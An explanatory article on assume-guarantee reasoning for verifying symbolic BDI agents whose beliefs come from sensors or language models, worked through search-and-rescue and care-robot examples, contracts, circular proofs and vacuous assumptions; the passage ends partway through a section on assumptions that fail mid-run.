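# Assume-guarantee reasoning for verified agents whose inputs may be false

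## What does a proof about a symbolic agent establish?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of proving that one part of a system behaves correctly if the rest of the system behaves as required. An engineer states an assumption about the part's surroundings, proves what the part guarantees when that assumption holds, and then looks for separate evidence that it does hold.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is particularly useful for robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems whose high-level decisions come from a symbolic agent, a program that chooses actions by applying explicit rules to logical statements. Properties of these rules can be proved mathematically, but the statements they are applied to come from cameras, neural networks or language models, any of which may be wrong. The robot can therefore do harm even when the proof about the agent is correct.

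### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most symbolic agents in this field follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) defines beliefs as the agent's view of the world, which may be partial or inaccurate. Desires are the states of the world the agent aims for, and intentions are the desires it has adopted and is pursuing. In most implementations, a programmer writes plans in advance and the agent selects among them while it runs.

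"Believes" is a technical term here. An agent believes a statement if it is in a stored set or follows from that set by the program's rules.

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives a small plan as an example. If the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. It adds this belief because the plan reached its final line, without any sensor confirming that it ate.

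Other beliefs come from outside the agent. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that use true-or-false statements derived from sensor readings, including those of image classifiers built by machine learning. These statements are input predicates, which are statements about the world that the agent receives from another component. On a satellite, for instance, the control software works with numbers such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent works with statements such as "a thruster is broken". Some component has to translate the numbers into statements, and the agent cannot check the translation itself.

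Engineers choose this layered design partly to help with proof. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies to a destination, and the agent steps in only to choose a new destination or deal with a fault. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic components make all such executive decisions so that people can verify them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) follows that advice in a design for nuclear sites and confines machine learning to narrower jobs such as classifying images.

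### Model checking

These proofs usually rely on model checking, which automatically explores every possible run of a program, or of a model of it, to test whether a property always holds. In their tutorial slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis explain it with a short program that sets x to 1, 2, 3 or 4 at random. Until x equals 2, the program adds one if x is less than 2 and subtracts one if x is greater than 2. The property to check is that x eventually equals 2.

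There are four runs: 2 immediately, 1 then 2, 3 then 2, and 4 then 3 then 2. The model checker searches for a run in which x never equals 2. It finds none, so the property holds. If it had found one, it would have returned that run as a counterexample, which is often the most useful result for a programmer. Testing would have checked only some of the runs. The difference is trivial for a program this small, but an agent that reacts to changing inputs has far too many runs to try by hand.

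Three symbols are enough to state the properties that matter here:

- □p means that p holds at every moment from now on.
- ◇p means that p holds at some moment, now or later.
- B p means that the agent believes p.

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues use a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine, which records each choice point and backtracks to try the alternatives. The result therefore applies to the program that will run on the robot, whereas other tools would check a simplified model of it. Running the checker is slow. Dennis, Fisher and Webster write in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* that a typical verification takes minutes or hours, and days in extreme cases. Fisher told Luke Muehlhauser in the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* that the aim is to keep the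 agent as small as possible, because the rules stay fairly readable as their number grows but the proof methods do not scale so well.

AJPF evaluates B p by checking whether p is among the beliefs in the data structure that represents the agent, or follows from them. It does not compare p with the world. Luckcuck and colleagues give as a typical property that an agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location", which a robot can satisfy without having reached that location.

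### From outcomes to choices

A traditional safety property, □¬bad, means that nothing bad ever happens. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with □B¬bad, described as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". It treats goals the same way, replacing ◇good with ◇B good. The original form is a world property, which concerns what happens regardless of what the agent believes, while the replacement is a belief-relative property, which concerns what the agent does or concludes given its beliefs, true or false.

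Their formula differs slightly from their gloss. Read strictly, □B¬bad requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. "Never believes that something bad happens" is □¬B bad, which an agent with no beliefs on the subject satisfies. AJPF's property language attaches B only to simple statements without a "not" inside, so it can directly express only the second version. The difference causes no problems in their examples, but it matters for any agent that treats the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing bad is happening.

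Fisher and colleagues connect the idea to action by adding a further condition that the agent never forms an intention to achieve something it believes would eventually lead to something bad. A proof of this kind covers the agent's choices but not their effects.

One practical reason to verify only the agent's choices is that nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will bring about. A more detailed model is of limited help. Dennis and colleagues point out that a model of the whole system, including its environment, rests on many assumptions, and that these end up deep inside executable code, where the users of the proof, and even the modellers, may not notice them. The established alternative was the hybrid automaton, which combines discrete states with equations for the continuous behaviour in each state. Verification of such models scales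 badly as the decision-making becomes more complex, and often has to treat the system as one unit. An agent's choices are finite in number, so a tool can go through them.

Fisher and colleagues also appeal to how people judge one another. We say that someone behaved safely if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could see. Aircraft certification already works this way. Assessors usually assume that a pilot with proper information will act to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely analyse the pilot any further. They don't need to assume good intentions in an agent, because its intentions are data structures that a model checker can read.

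Their remaining reason is that a belief-relative proof helps distinguish accidental from deliberate danger. If a robot causes harm, the proof makes it possible to tell whether its beliefs were inaccurate, in which case they call the agent "innocent", or whether it had the right beliefs and acted anyway. This distinction matters a good deal for assigning blame and making repairs, but less to the person harmed.

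Fisher and colleagues split the question of whether a system is correct into two: whether it makes only correct choices given what it believes, and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. They acknowledge that they address only the first.

In one of their examples, a satellite is supposed to keep to a path, but no one can prove that it always will, because a broken fuel line may push it off. They would like to show instead that if the satellite leaves the path, it will eventually recognise this, and that once it has recognised this, it will intend to return. AJPF can establish the second claim from the agent's code. The first is a claim about the satellite's sensors and has to be established by other means.

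### The search-and-rescue robot

The most complete simple example is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. Dennis and colleagues model the site as a grid with a human in one square. The robot detects the human only when both are in the same square. Its goal is to reach a state in which it can leave. Under its program, it reaches that state when it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. It concludes that the area is empty when it believes that each square is empty.

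The property they check is this:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

In words, whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty.

To check this, the tool needs a substitute for the sensors. The robot can come to believe that a human is present only through perception, so without perceptions the model checker would explore only the runs in which the robot sees nobody. Each time the program asks for perceptions, Dennis and colleagues therefore choose at random whether the robot sees a human. AJPF treats each random choice as a fork in the run and explores both branches, until it has covered every pattern of sightings that could affect the agent.

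Some of these patterns make little physical sense, such as a motionless human who flickers in and out of view. Including them is harmless, because a property that holds on every branch also holds on the realistic ones. AJPF verified the property on every branch, including those where the sensor is wrong.

The computation needed for this thoroughness grows quickly with the number of input predicates. Ferrando and colleagues describe a cruise-control agent with four: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each time the agent requests perceptions, the verifier must explore 16 branches, one for each subset of the four. They can cut this to 12 by assuming that no driver brakes and accelerates at once. But if the software crashes when a driver presses both pedals, the verification will succeed without detecting the crash.

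The unrestricted version has no such gap, and the rescue robot's property holds whatever its sensors report. This may not help a survivor, however. Fisher and colleagues say that the robot could be wrong, since its sensors might miss someone under the rubble. They do not consider the system incorrect in that case, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. The property therefore still holds if the robot concludes that the area is empty and leaves a survivor behind.

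To get from beliefs to the survivor, Dennis and colleagues add hypotheses about the world, and they add them after the model checking, by ordinary logical deduction. They start from a second property that AJPF has verified: if the robot never believes that it sees a human, then for each square of the grid it will eventually believe that it is in that square. The hypotheses are these:

1. The sensors are correct. At every moment, the robot believes that it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square.
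2. The motors are correct. At every moment, the robot believes that it is in a given square if and only if it is in that square.
3. The human stays in one square throughout.

The conclusion is that the robot will eventually find the human, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes that it sees the human. Suppose that the robot never believes that it sees a human. The verified property guarantees that it will at some point believe that it is in the human's square, wherever that is. It is then really there by hypothesis 2, and so is the human by hypothesis 3. Hypothesis 1 implies that the robot now believes that it sees a human, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot does believe this at some moment, and it is right by hypothesis 1. An automatic theorem prover found the proof without help for a three-by-three grid.

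The proof needs Hypothesis 2 because the robot's plan adds the belief that it is in the new square and then calls the motors. Without that hypothesis, a robot with a jammed wheel could believe it had visited the whole grid without moving. The proof also needs Hypothesis 3, because if the human can walk about, the two might keep missing each other. One advantage of the method is that it states these conditions separately, so a user can read and dispute them. If someone later learns more about the sensors, they can change the hypothesis without redoing the agent's verification.

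The same approach extends to teams, such as one in which a second robot lifts rubble. AJPF checks each robot separately, with random perceptions and messages, and establishes two results. Whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, it will eventually believe it has sent the lifter a message with the position. Whenever the lifter believes it has received such a message, it will eventually believe the human is free. Connecting these results requires an assumption about the radio, namely that if the searcher believes it has sent the message, the lifter will eventually believe it has received the message. Together, the two results and the assumption imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter will eventually believe the human is free. This is the simplest form of assume-guarantee reasoning, and it means AJPF doesn't have to explore both robots at once.

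The conclusion is still about a belief. In this version the lifter decides that the human is free because it has moved some rubble. Dennis and colleagues also consider a more careful lifter, which keeps lifting until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. They cannot prove that this lifter will ever believe the human to be free, because the sensors might never give that signal. The better design therefore needs a stronger assumption, that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear.

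### Proofs about ethical rules

Such proofs can also cover moral rules. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent that ranks its plans by an ethical policy and verified that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". As before, the proof does not establish that those beliefs are true.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a robot that can step in when a person heads towards danger. A governor agent compares the possible tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which serve as a test code despite their known faults. The comparisons reach the agent as beliefs, for example that task 1 is better than, worse than or equal to task 2 by the first law. The model checker supplied every combination of these beliefs for two and for three tasks. It verified,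 for instance, that if the agent picked a task that violated the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, then every other task violated the first or second law. The check did not cover whether a given task would really keep the person further from harm, because that belief was an input.

Dennis and Fisher also took the choice of laws as given. They stress that they verified adherence to the ordering and did not validate the ordering against anyone's values. Their work on a smart home shows why this matters. The home was supposed to evacuate its residents in a fire, turning on the lights first if it was dark. Its ethical theory was the principle of double effect, which forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had given "lights on" a value of −1, for the electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. But people needed the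 lights to see their way out, so the lights were a bad consequence that served as a means to a good one, and the home would not evacuate them. Every input was true and the program applied the theory correctly. A proof about an agent's decisions thus leaves room for two kinds of failure, a bad rule, as in the smart home, and a false belief. From here on, we assume that everyone is happy with the rule.

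### The care robot

In a hypothetical example, a robot in a residential care home delivers laundry and meals and checks on people. Its one rule about doors is that it may enter a room only if it does not believe "private" or it does believe "emergency". The input predicate "private" means that the room's resident has asked for privacy, and "emergency" means that someone in the room needs urgent help. The rule permits entry but never requires it, so a robot that never entered any room would comply.

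A language model reads a transcript of what residents say and reports, for each room, whether each of the predicates "private" and "emergency" is true. The robot believes the predicates that the model reports as true and has no other beliefs about privacy or emergencies.

This arrangement is plausible. Agiollo and Omicini write that dozens of new frameworks for combining machine learning with BDI agents appear every year. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one, NatBDI, in which beliefs are sentences in natural language and a learned model predicts whether they entail the condition of a plan. The care robot's design is more conservative. Its language model stays outside the rules and passes two true-or-false values to a short symbolic program, which does the rest.

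There are only four cases for that program to handle:

| Believes "private" | Believes "emergency" | May the robot enter? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes |

Write "enter" for the moment at which the robot goes through the door. The two kinds of property then look like this:

| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative property | □(enter ⇒ (¬B private ∨ B emergency)) | Whenever the robot enters, it does not believe that the resident asked for privacy, or it believes that there is an emergency. |
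| World property | □(enter ⇒ (¬private ∨ emergency)) | Whenever the robot enters, the resident has not asked for privacy, or there is an emergency. |

The formulas differ only in the two occurrences of B. A model checker can check the belief-relative one using the same method as for the rescue robot. Each time the program reads its inputs, the checker creates four branches, one for each row of the first table, and confirms that the robot stays out in the third. These branches replace the language model, so the result would be just as valid if two coin flips supplied the inputs.

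Suppose that in one run Mrs. Adler calls through the door, "My sister's here, give us an hour, would you?" She is asking for privacy, though she uses no word like "private" or "alone". The language model classifies the request as small talk.

| Moment | In the world | The robot's beliefs | The robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs. Adler asks for privacy; there is no emergency | neither "private" nor "emergency" | waits in the corridor with the laundry |
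| 2 | the request still stands; there is no emergency | neither "private" nor "emergency" | enters |

At moment 2 the robot enters and does not believe "private", so the belief-relative property holds. But in the world, "private" is true and "emergency" is false, so the world property fails. The robot's code has no bug, and the model checker correctly passed this case, which is in the first row of the table of permissions.

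The run also shows why the rule should be worded carefully. The robot could proceed unless it believed that Mrs. Adler was not happy to be disturbed, so it was free to act when the language model reported nothing either way.

The logical repair is as easy as it was for the rescue robot. If we assume that, at every moment, the robot believes "private" if and only if it is true, and likewise for "emergency", then the world property follows from the belief-relative one in a single step. But this assumption covers every way a resident might ask to be left alone, whereas the rescue robot's assumption only described a sensor that either detects a body in a square or does not.

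## How does a proof use an assumption about inputs, and how is the assumption removed?

The care robot respects its residents' privacy if its beliefs about privacy and emergencies are correct. The method for turning that condition into a premise that someone can check separately comes from work on concurrent programs around 1980.

### Origins

When programs share memory, one may change a variable while another is using it. Jones (1981), in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, addressed this interference in a method for developing programs. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) proposed adding two conditions to a program's specification. A rely-condition states what the developer may assume about interference from outside, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference the program may cause.

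With earlier methods, programmers proved the finished components correct separately and then checked that the proofs did not interfere. Jones objected that this final check could expose a wrong assumption after people had built on it. If the conditions are in the specification from the start, each team can work from the specification alone. This is just as useful when one team writes a robot's rules and another company trains the model that supplies its inputs.

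Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981) developed a similar method for processes that communicate only by messages. According to Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1984) was the first work to write such specifications in temporal logic, the notation with □ and ◇.

People who use model checkers adopted the method because it saves memory. If a system has n parts with K states each, the whole may have as many as Kⁿ states, so ten parts with ten states each can produce ten billion combinations. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that checking the whole system at once is sometimes infeasible. The reason to split the proof is even stronger for the care robot, because a model checker can go through the agent's four cases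 but not everything a resident might say to a language model.

### The triple and the basic rule

The basic statement is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that component M satisfies property P under assumption A. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines this to mean that, for every environment E, if E ∥ M satisfies A, then E ∥ M satisfies P, where E ∥ M means E and M running together. Because the definition covers every E, engineers can prove a triple about an agent before anyone has chosen the component that will supply its inputs. If A is "true", the triple makes no assumption.

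The basic rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise about M₁: ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
- Premise about M₂: ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
- Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

In words, if M₁ satisfies P under A, and M₂ satisfies A unconditionally, then the two together satisfy P unconditionally.

The rule is sound because both premises apply to any run of the two components together. A holds in every run that includes M₂, so it holds in this one. P holds whenever M₁ runs in a system where A holds, so P holds too. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) presents the same argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some run of the pair breaks P. M₂'s part of that run is something M₂ can do, so it satisfies A. But then M₁ could break P in surroundings that satisfy A, which contradicts the premise about M₁.

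The argument requires every run of the pair to also be a possible run of each component. M₂ must therefore satisfy A in the environment that M₁ creates for it, and a laboratory test of M₂ alone may not reproduce that environment.

The rule is also complete, meaning that if the pair satisfies P, some assumption makes both premises true. The proof of completeness uses a full description of M₂ as the assumption. Namjoshi and Trefler concede that this makes the rule "in some sense, trivially complete", since an assumption as complicated as M₂ saves no work. The rule is useful only when a much simpler assumption is enough. A tool can sometimes find one automatically. For the care robot, two short formulas are enough, however large the language model is.

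### The care robot, line by line

Here M₁ is the agent, M₂ is the language model together with whatever carries residents' words to it, and P is the world property. The statements below apply at every moment, so each has an implicit □ in front.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter ⇒ (¬B private ∨ B emergency) | proved about the agent by model checking |
| 2 | private ⇒ B private | claimed about the language model |
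| 3 | B emergency ⇒ emergency | claimed about the language model |
| 4 | ¬B private ⇒ ¬private | logic, from line 2 |
| 5 | enter ⇒ (¬private ∨ emergency) | logic, from lines 1, 3 and 4 |

Whenever the robot enters a room, it either does not believe "private" or believes "emergency" (line 1). If it does not believe "private", the resident has not asked for privacy (line 4). If it believes "emergency", there is an emergency (line 3). The world property holds in both cases.

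Lines 2 and 3 form the assumption A, so the table establishes ⟨A⟩ agent ⟨P⟩, the premise about M₁. It provides no evidence for the premise about M₂, that the language model makes A true. Discharging an assumption means showing that it holds, so that the conclusion no longer depends on it. Until someone discharges lines 2 and 3, the engineers have proved only that the robot respects privacy if the language model meets these two conditions. When Mrs. Adler asked for an hour with her sister and the model took it for small talk, line 2 was false, so the derivation did not apply to that run.

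The assumption is weaker than requiring the robot to believe each predicate exactly when it is true. Line 2 rules out the case where a resident has asked for privacy but the robot does not believe so. Line 3 rules out a false belief that there is an emergency. The robot may still wrongly believe that someone wants privacy, or fail to notice an emergency, without breaking the world property. The first error delays the laundry. The second could leave a resident on the floor behind a closed door, which is much worse than an interruption. The world property does not cover this error because it only restricts when the robot may enter. A proof that the robot comes to help would need a different rule and a different assumption, including emergency ⇒ B emergency.

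Lines 2 and 3 also combine two steps that engineers can separate. The language model produces reports, and the agent's code turns these into beliefs. Write R private for "the model reports private". Line 2 then follows from two smaller claims:

- private ⇒ R private, a claim about the language model;
- R private ⇒ B private, a claim about the agent's input code.

A model checker can examine the claim about the input code. It may well find a fault, because an agent that reads its inputs once a second can hold an outdated belief between readings. The derivation uses only the robot's beliefs when it enters, so the robot only needs to read the latest report immediately before entering. Line 3 splits in the same way, into B emergency ⇒ R emergency and R emergency ⇒ emergency.

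Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, draw the boundary in the same place for a drone that inspects pylons. They verify the code that converts the drone's battery reading into "ok", "low" or "critical", because its logic can be inspected, and make their assumptions about the readings that go into it. They give these assumptions directly to the model checker, which tests the formula "assumptions ⇒ property", whereas Dennis and colleagues added the rescue robot's hypotheses after the model checking. Both approaches produce a conditional result. With Dinh and Holvoet's, the checker can return a counterexample that shows which assumption is missing, and they found some of their assumptions this way.

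### Contracts

If different people supply the agent and the language model, each needs a contract, which is a document that states what their component may assume and what it must do. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) summarises a version in which a contract is a triple (V, A, G). V is a set of variables, A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A and G are both sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of the variables' values over time.

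A component M satisfies the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, which means that every behaviour of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. In logical notation, M satisfies A ⇒ G. M may do anything when the assumption fails and still satisfy the contract. A contract without an assumption is often impossible to meet. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a digital circuit that expects each input line to carry a 0 or a 1. If a line carries a voltage halfway between, no one can say what the circuit will output.

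The care home needs two contracts. Let A now stand for lines 2 and 3, P for the world property, and T for the claim that the transcript records exactly what the residents say.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A | P |
| Language model | T | A |

Li and colleagues describe two basic checks on a contract. A contract is consistent if some component could satisfy it, and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption. These checks catch assumptions that contradict themselves, but not an assumption that could be true and happens to be false, such as a claim that a particular language model never misses a request for privacy.

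**Refinement** determines when one contract can replace another. Contract C refines C′, written C ≤ C′, if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

A weaker assumption allows more behaviours, so it is the larger set, which can make the symbols confusing. Suppose the care home wants to change its language model. If a new model meets the same guarantee even with a garbled transcript, its contract refines the old one and the agent's proof still holds. If a new model meets the guarantee only for requests in English, its contract does not refine the old one, because it adds an assumption. The home would then have to show that residents always ask for privacy in English.

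**Composition** gives the contract of two components that run together. It requires each guarantee to include its own condition, so that one writes A ⇒ G in place of G. This does not change which components satisfy the contract. Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts*, who use contracts to build robot missions out of smaller tasks, give these formulas, where the bar means "not":

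- Guarantee of the whole: G₁ ∩ G₂
- Assumption of the whole: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ <span style="text-decoration:overline">(G₁ ∩ G₂)</span>

The guarantee is that both components do what their contracts require. The assumption has a term in addition to A₁ ∩ A₂ because one component may supply what the other assumes.

For the care robot, the guarantees are T ⇒ A for the language model and A ⇒ P for the agent. The assumption of the whole becomes:

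(T ∧ A) ∨ (T ∧ ¬A) ∨ (A ∧ ¬P)

The cases T ∧ A and T ∧ ¬A combine to give T. A ∧ ¬P describes an agent that breaks its own contract, and the engineers can drop this case because they have proved that their agent does not. This leaves T as the only assumption. The guarantees T ⇒ A and A ⇒ P together imply T ⇒ P, so the robot respects privacy if the transcript is accurate. A no longer appears in the assumption, which is how the algebra represents discharge. The calculation still assumes that the language model satisfies its contract.

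Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) automate this kind of simplification in *Pacti*. They call terms such as T ∧ ¬A "failure terms" because they describe a component that received what it assumed but did not deliver what it guaranteed. Their tool uses these terms to simplify the assumption and then discards them.

Something must also guarantee T. The microphones and the speech recogniser could do so under a contract that assumes residents speak within range. Namjoshi and Trefler state the rule for a chain of any length, in which each component's guarantee is the next one's assumption. In a care home, the chain eventually reaches people and a building, whose behaviour no contract can guarantee.

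Engineers can also work backwards. The **quotient** of two contracts takes the contract wanted for the whole system and the contract of a part they already have, and gives the contract for the missing part. Incer and colleagues write it as follows, with (A, G) for the whole and (A′, G′) for the existing part:

(A ∩ (¬A′ ∪ G′), (A′ ∩ G) ∪ ¬A ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′))

If the whole must guarantee P when T holds, and the agent guarantees P when A holds, then the guarantee in the quotient, the contract for the missing part, simplifies to T ⇒ A. This is what the language model's contract requires. The quotient is only as lenient as the contracts it is computed from. If the engineers had written the agent's contract with the unnecessary assumption that every belief is correct in both directions, the quotient would have required that of the language model too.

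Until recently, tools could compute composition and quotient only for contracts with no notion of time. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended these computations to a class of temporal formulas that covers starting conditions, conditions that always hold and conditions that hold again and again. In their example, an automatic braking system, one assumption is that an "urgent" flag is true whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres. This has the same form as private ⇒ B private. No component produces the flag, so it remains an input of the combined system and someone else has to discharge the assumption.

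The same example shows how much the wording of an assumption can matter. The earlier case study that Narter and colleagues adapted assumed that the urgent flag and a separate warning flag would each be off again and again. Under that assumption, the flags could alternate forever so that one was always on and the car could never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both flags are off at the same time again and again.

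### When each side relies on the other

The basic rule works in one direction, from the language model to the agent. But a robot's actions usually affect what it perceives next. For instance, Dinh and Holvoet assume that the drone's altitude reading rises when the drone takes off and falls to zero only when it lands.

The care robot would have this problem if it called staff by announcing emergencies over a loudspeaker. The microphones would pick up the announcement, and the language model might then report an emergency because of it. The model can avoid false reports only if the robot makes no false announcements, which in turn requires that the model make no false reports, so each side's guarantee is the other's assumption. An argument from these two guarantees that neither error will ever happen is circular, and only some arguments of this form are valid.

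Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two tiny processes. One controls a variable c and keeps copying d into it, while the other controls d and keeps copying c into it. Both variables start at 0.

| Property | First process | Second process | Do both properties hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | keeps c at 0 if d is always 0 | keeps d at 0 if c is always 0 | yes |
| eventually 1 | makes c 1 if d is eventually 1 | makes d 1 if c is eventually 1 | no, both stay at 0 forever |

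The two rows have the same logical form, and both processes satisfy their conditional guarantees in each. "Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a particular moment. If either variable ever changed, there would be a first change. But the process that made it would have copied a value from when both variables were still 0, so no first change can happen. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen at some point. A failure to act, which Abadi and Lamport call a sin of omission, does not happen at any particular moment, so there is no first failure to rule out and the same argument does not apply.

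Abadi and Lamport make the valid version precise by strengthening the meaning of a contract. If the assumption holds up to step n, the guarantee must hold up to step n + 1. The ordinary formula A ⇒ G is weaker, because it would let a component break its guarantee at step 5 if its surroundings later broke the assumption at step 9. No real component could exploit this, because it would have to predict what its surroundings would do.

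With the stronger meaning, the loudspeaker argument works. Suppose that engineers can show two things:

- The language model makes no false emergency report at a given step if the robot has made no false announcement at any earlier step.
- The robot makes no false announcement at a given step if the model has made no false report at any earlier step.

At the first step there are no earlier steps, so both conditions are met and neither error occurs. At the second step, neither error has occurred before, so neither occurs now, and the same reasoning covers every later step. This shows only that the loudspeaker adds no new source of error as long as neither side makes the first mistake. It does not make the language model more reliable, and someone still has to show that the model makes no false reports from an uncontaminated transcript.

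The one-step delay is needed even for safety properties. Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu show this in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning* with two copies of a process that can perform actions a and b in either order. The copies share their actions, so each action happens only when both perform it. The desired property is that a comes first. If we assume that the other copy always starts with a, each copy must also start with a, because it cannot perform b alone. Each copy thus satisfies the property under an assumption that follows from the property itself. Yet when the two run together, both can start with b. They then break the property at the same instant, so neither needs the other to have broken it earlier.

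Eventualities can fail in more ordinary ways. Suppose the care robot knocks on Mrs. Adler's door only after the language model reports that she is free, and Mrs. Adler says she is free only when someone knocks. If the model eventually reports that she is free, the robot will eventually knock. If the robot eventually knocks, the model will eventually report that she is free. Both statements are true, but neither event ever happens, and the robot waits in the corridor forever.

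Adding times can repair some circular arguments that something will eventually happen. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* develops a rule for this and applies it to a processor design in which instructions wait for one another's results. *The circular compositional proof*, a tutorial on such a design, explains that to prove an instruction's inputs arrive by time t, one assumes only that other instructions deliver their results up to time t − 1. This works because an instruction waits only for results from earlier instructions, so the chain of waiting must end when followed back in time. The waiting between the robot and Mrs. Adler has no such end, so adding times to that argument would only show that it has no starting point.

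The robot's program can provide a starting point if it makes the robot knock after an hour regardless of what the language model has reported, because the knock then depends only on a clock. Mrs. Adler's answer depends on the knock, and the model's report depends on her answer, so the assumptions run in one direction and the basic rule can handle them. Pacti requires the same of the contracts it composes, and returns an error if each component's assumption depends on the other's output. In the loudspeaker example, the engineers could meet this requirement by keeping the robot's own announcements out of the transcript.

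## What remains of the proof when an input is false?

The proof about the care robot establishes a conditional, A ⇒ P, where A is the assumption about the language model's reports and P is the world property. In logic, "if A then P" is true whenever A is false, so it was still true when A was false and the robot walked in on Mrs. Adler.

P may still hold in such a run, for example if the robot has no laundry for her room or if she really needs help. But the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

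The belief-relative property still holds, because its proof did not use A. So if the log shows that the robot did not believe "private" when it entered, an investigator can skip the agent's rules and examine the language model, the transcript and the code that passes reports to the agent.

### Assumptions that can never hold

If no possible run satisfies the assumption, the proof succeeds whatever the program does. Such a proof is vacuous.

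It is easy to write contradictory assumptions by accident. Suppose one engineer assumes that the language model reports on every room at every step, and a colleague adds the assumption that the model is still loading at step 1 and reports nothing. No run satisfies both, so a model checker given "assumptions ⇒ P" finds no run that meets the assumptions and breaks P, and it passes the robot. It would also pass a robot that entered every room. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates program specifications written by language models, gives the same warning about preconditions. If a precondition is always false, every program passes verification.

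Contradictory hypotheses can be hard to spot by reading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A translation back into ordinary mathematics looked faithful, but a review of the proof found that two hypotheses, one on the completeness of the list of zeros and one on their order, contradicted each other. The project then added an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

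A more direct test is to search for a run that satisfies the assumptions and in which the property's trigger occurs. *FCP* (2026), a system for verifying designs generated by language models, does this. It returns either such a run or a proof that none exists, in which case it labels the property vacuous. For the care robot, the trigger is "enter". The test would catch both the contradiction about loading and a robot that never enters any room.

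That second fault is the more familiar one in hardware design. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, describe a system that satisfies the property "every request is acknowledged" because it never generates a request. They call vacuity a serious problem in practice, citing experience at IBM, where about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design.

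However, one example run is not enough. Suppose the assumptions include "no resident ever asks for privacy". A run in which nobody asks for privacy and the robot enters rooms could satisfy them, so the proof would pass the test. Yet P would hold even for a robot that ignored privacy altogether. The engineers should ask for a run for each situation the rule is meant to govern, including one in which a resident has asked for privacy and the robot stays out, and one in which the robot enters despite such a request because of an emergency. The cruise-control proof that excluded drivers who press both pedals would have failed a test of this kind.

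### When the assumption fails partway through a run

So far A has been a statement about a whole run, either true or false. But a language model may be right for weeks and then make one mistake, and what the proof still guarantees after that depends on how the engineers stated the result.

Suppose the robot acts at each step on the report from the previous step. A privacy request binds the robot from the step after the resident makes it, since the robot cannot honour a request before receiving it. The robot starts in the corridor, so nothing can go wrong at step 1. Mrs. Adler asks for privacy at step 5, the language model misses the request at that step, and every other report is correct.

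| What the engineers have proved | Steps at which P must hold in this run |
|---|---|
| If A always holds, P always holds | none |
| P holds for at least one step longer than A | 1 to 5 |
| P holds at each step if the report from the step before was correct | all except 6 |

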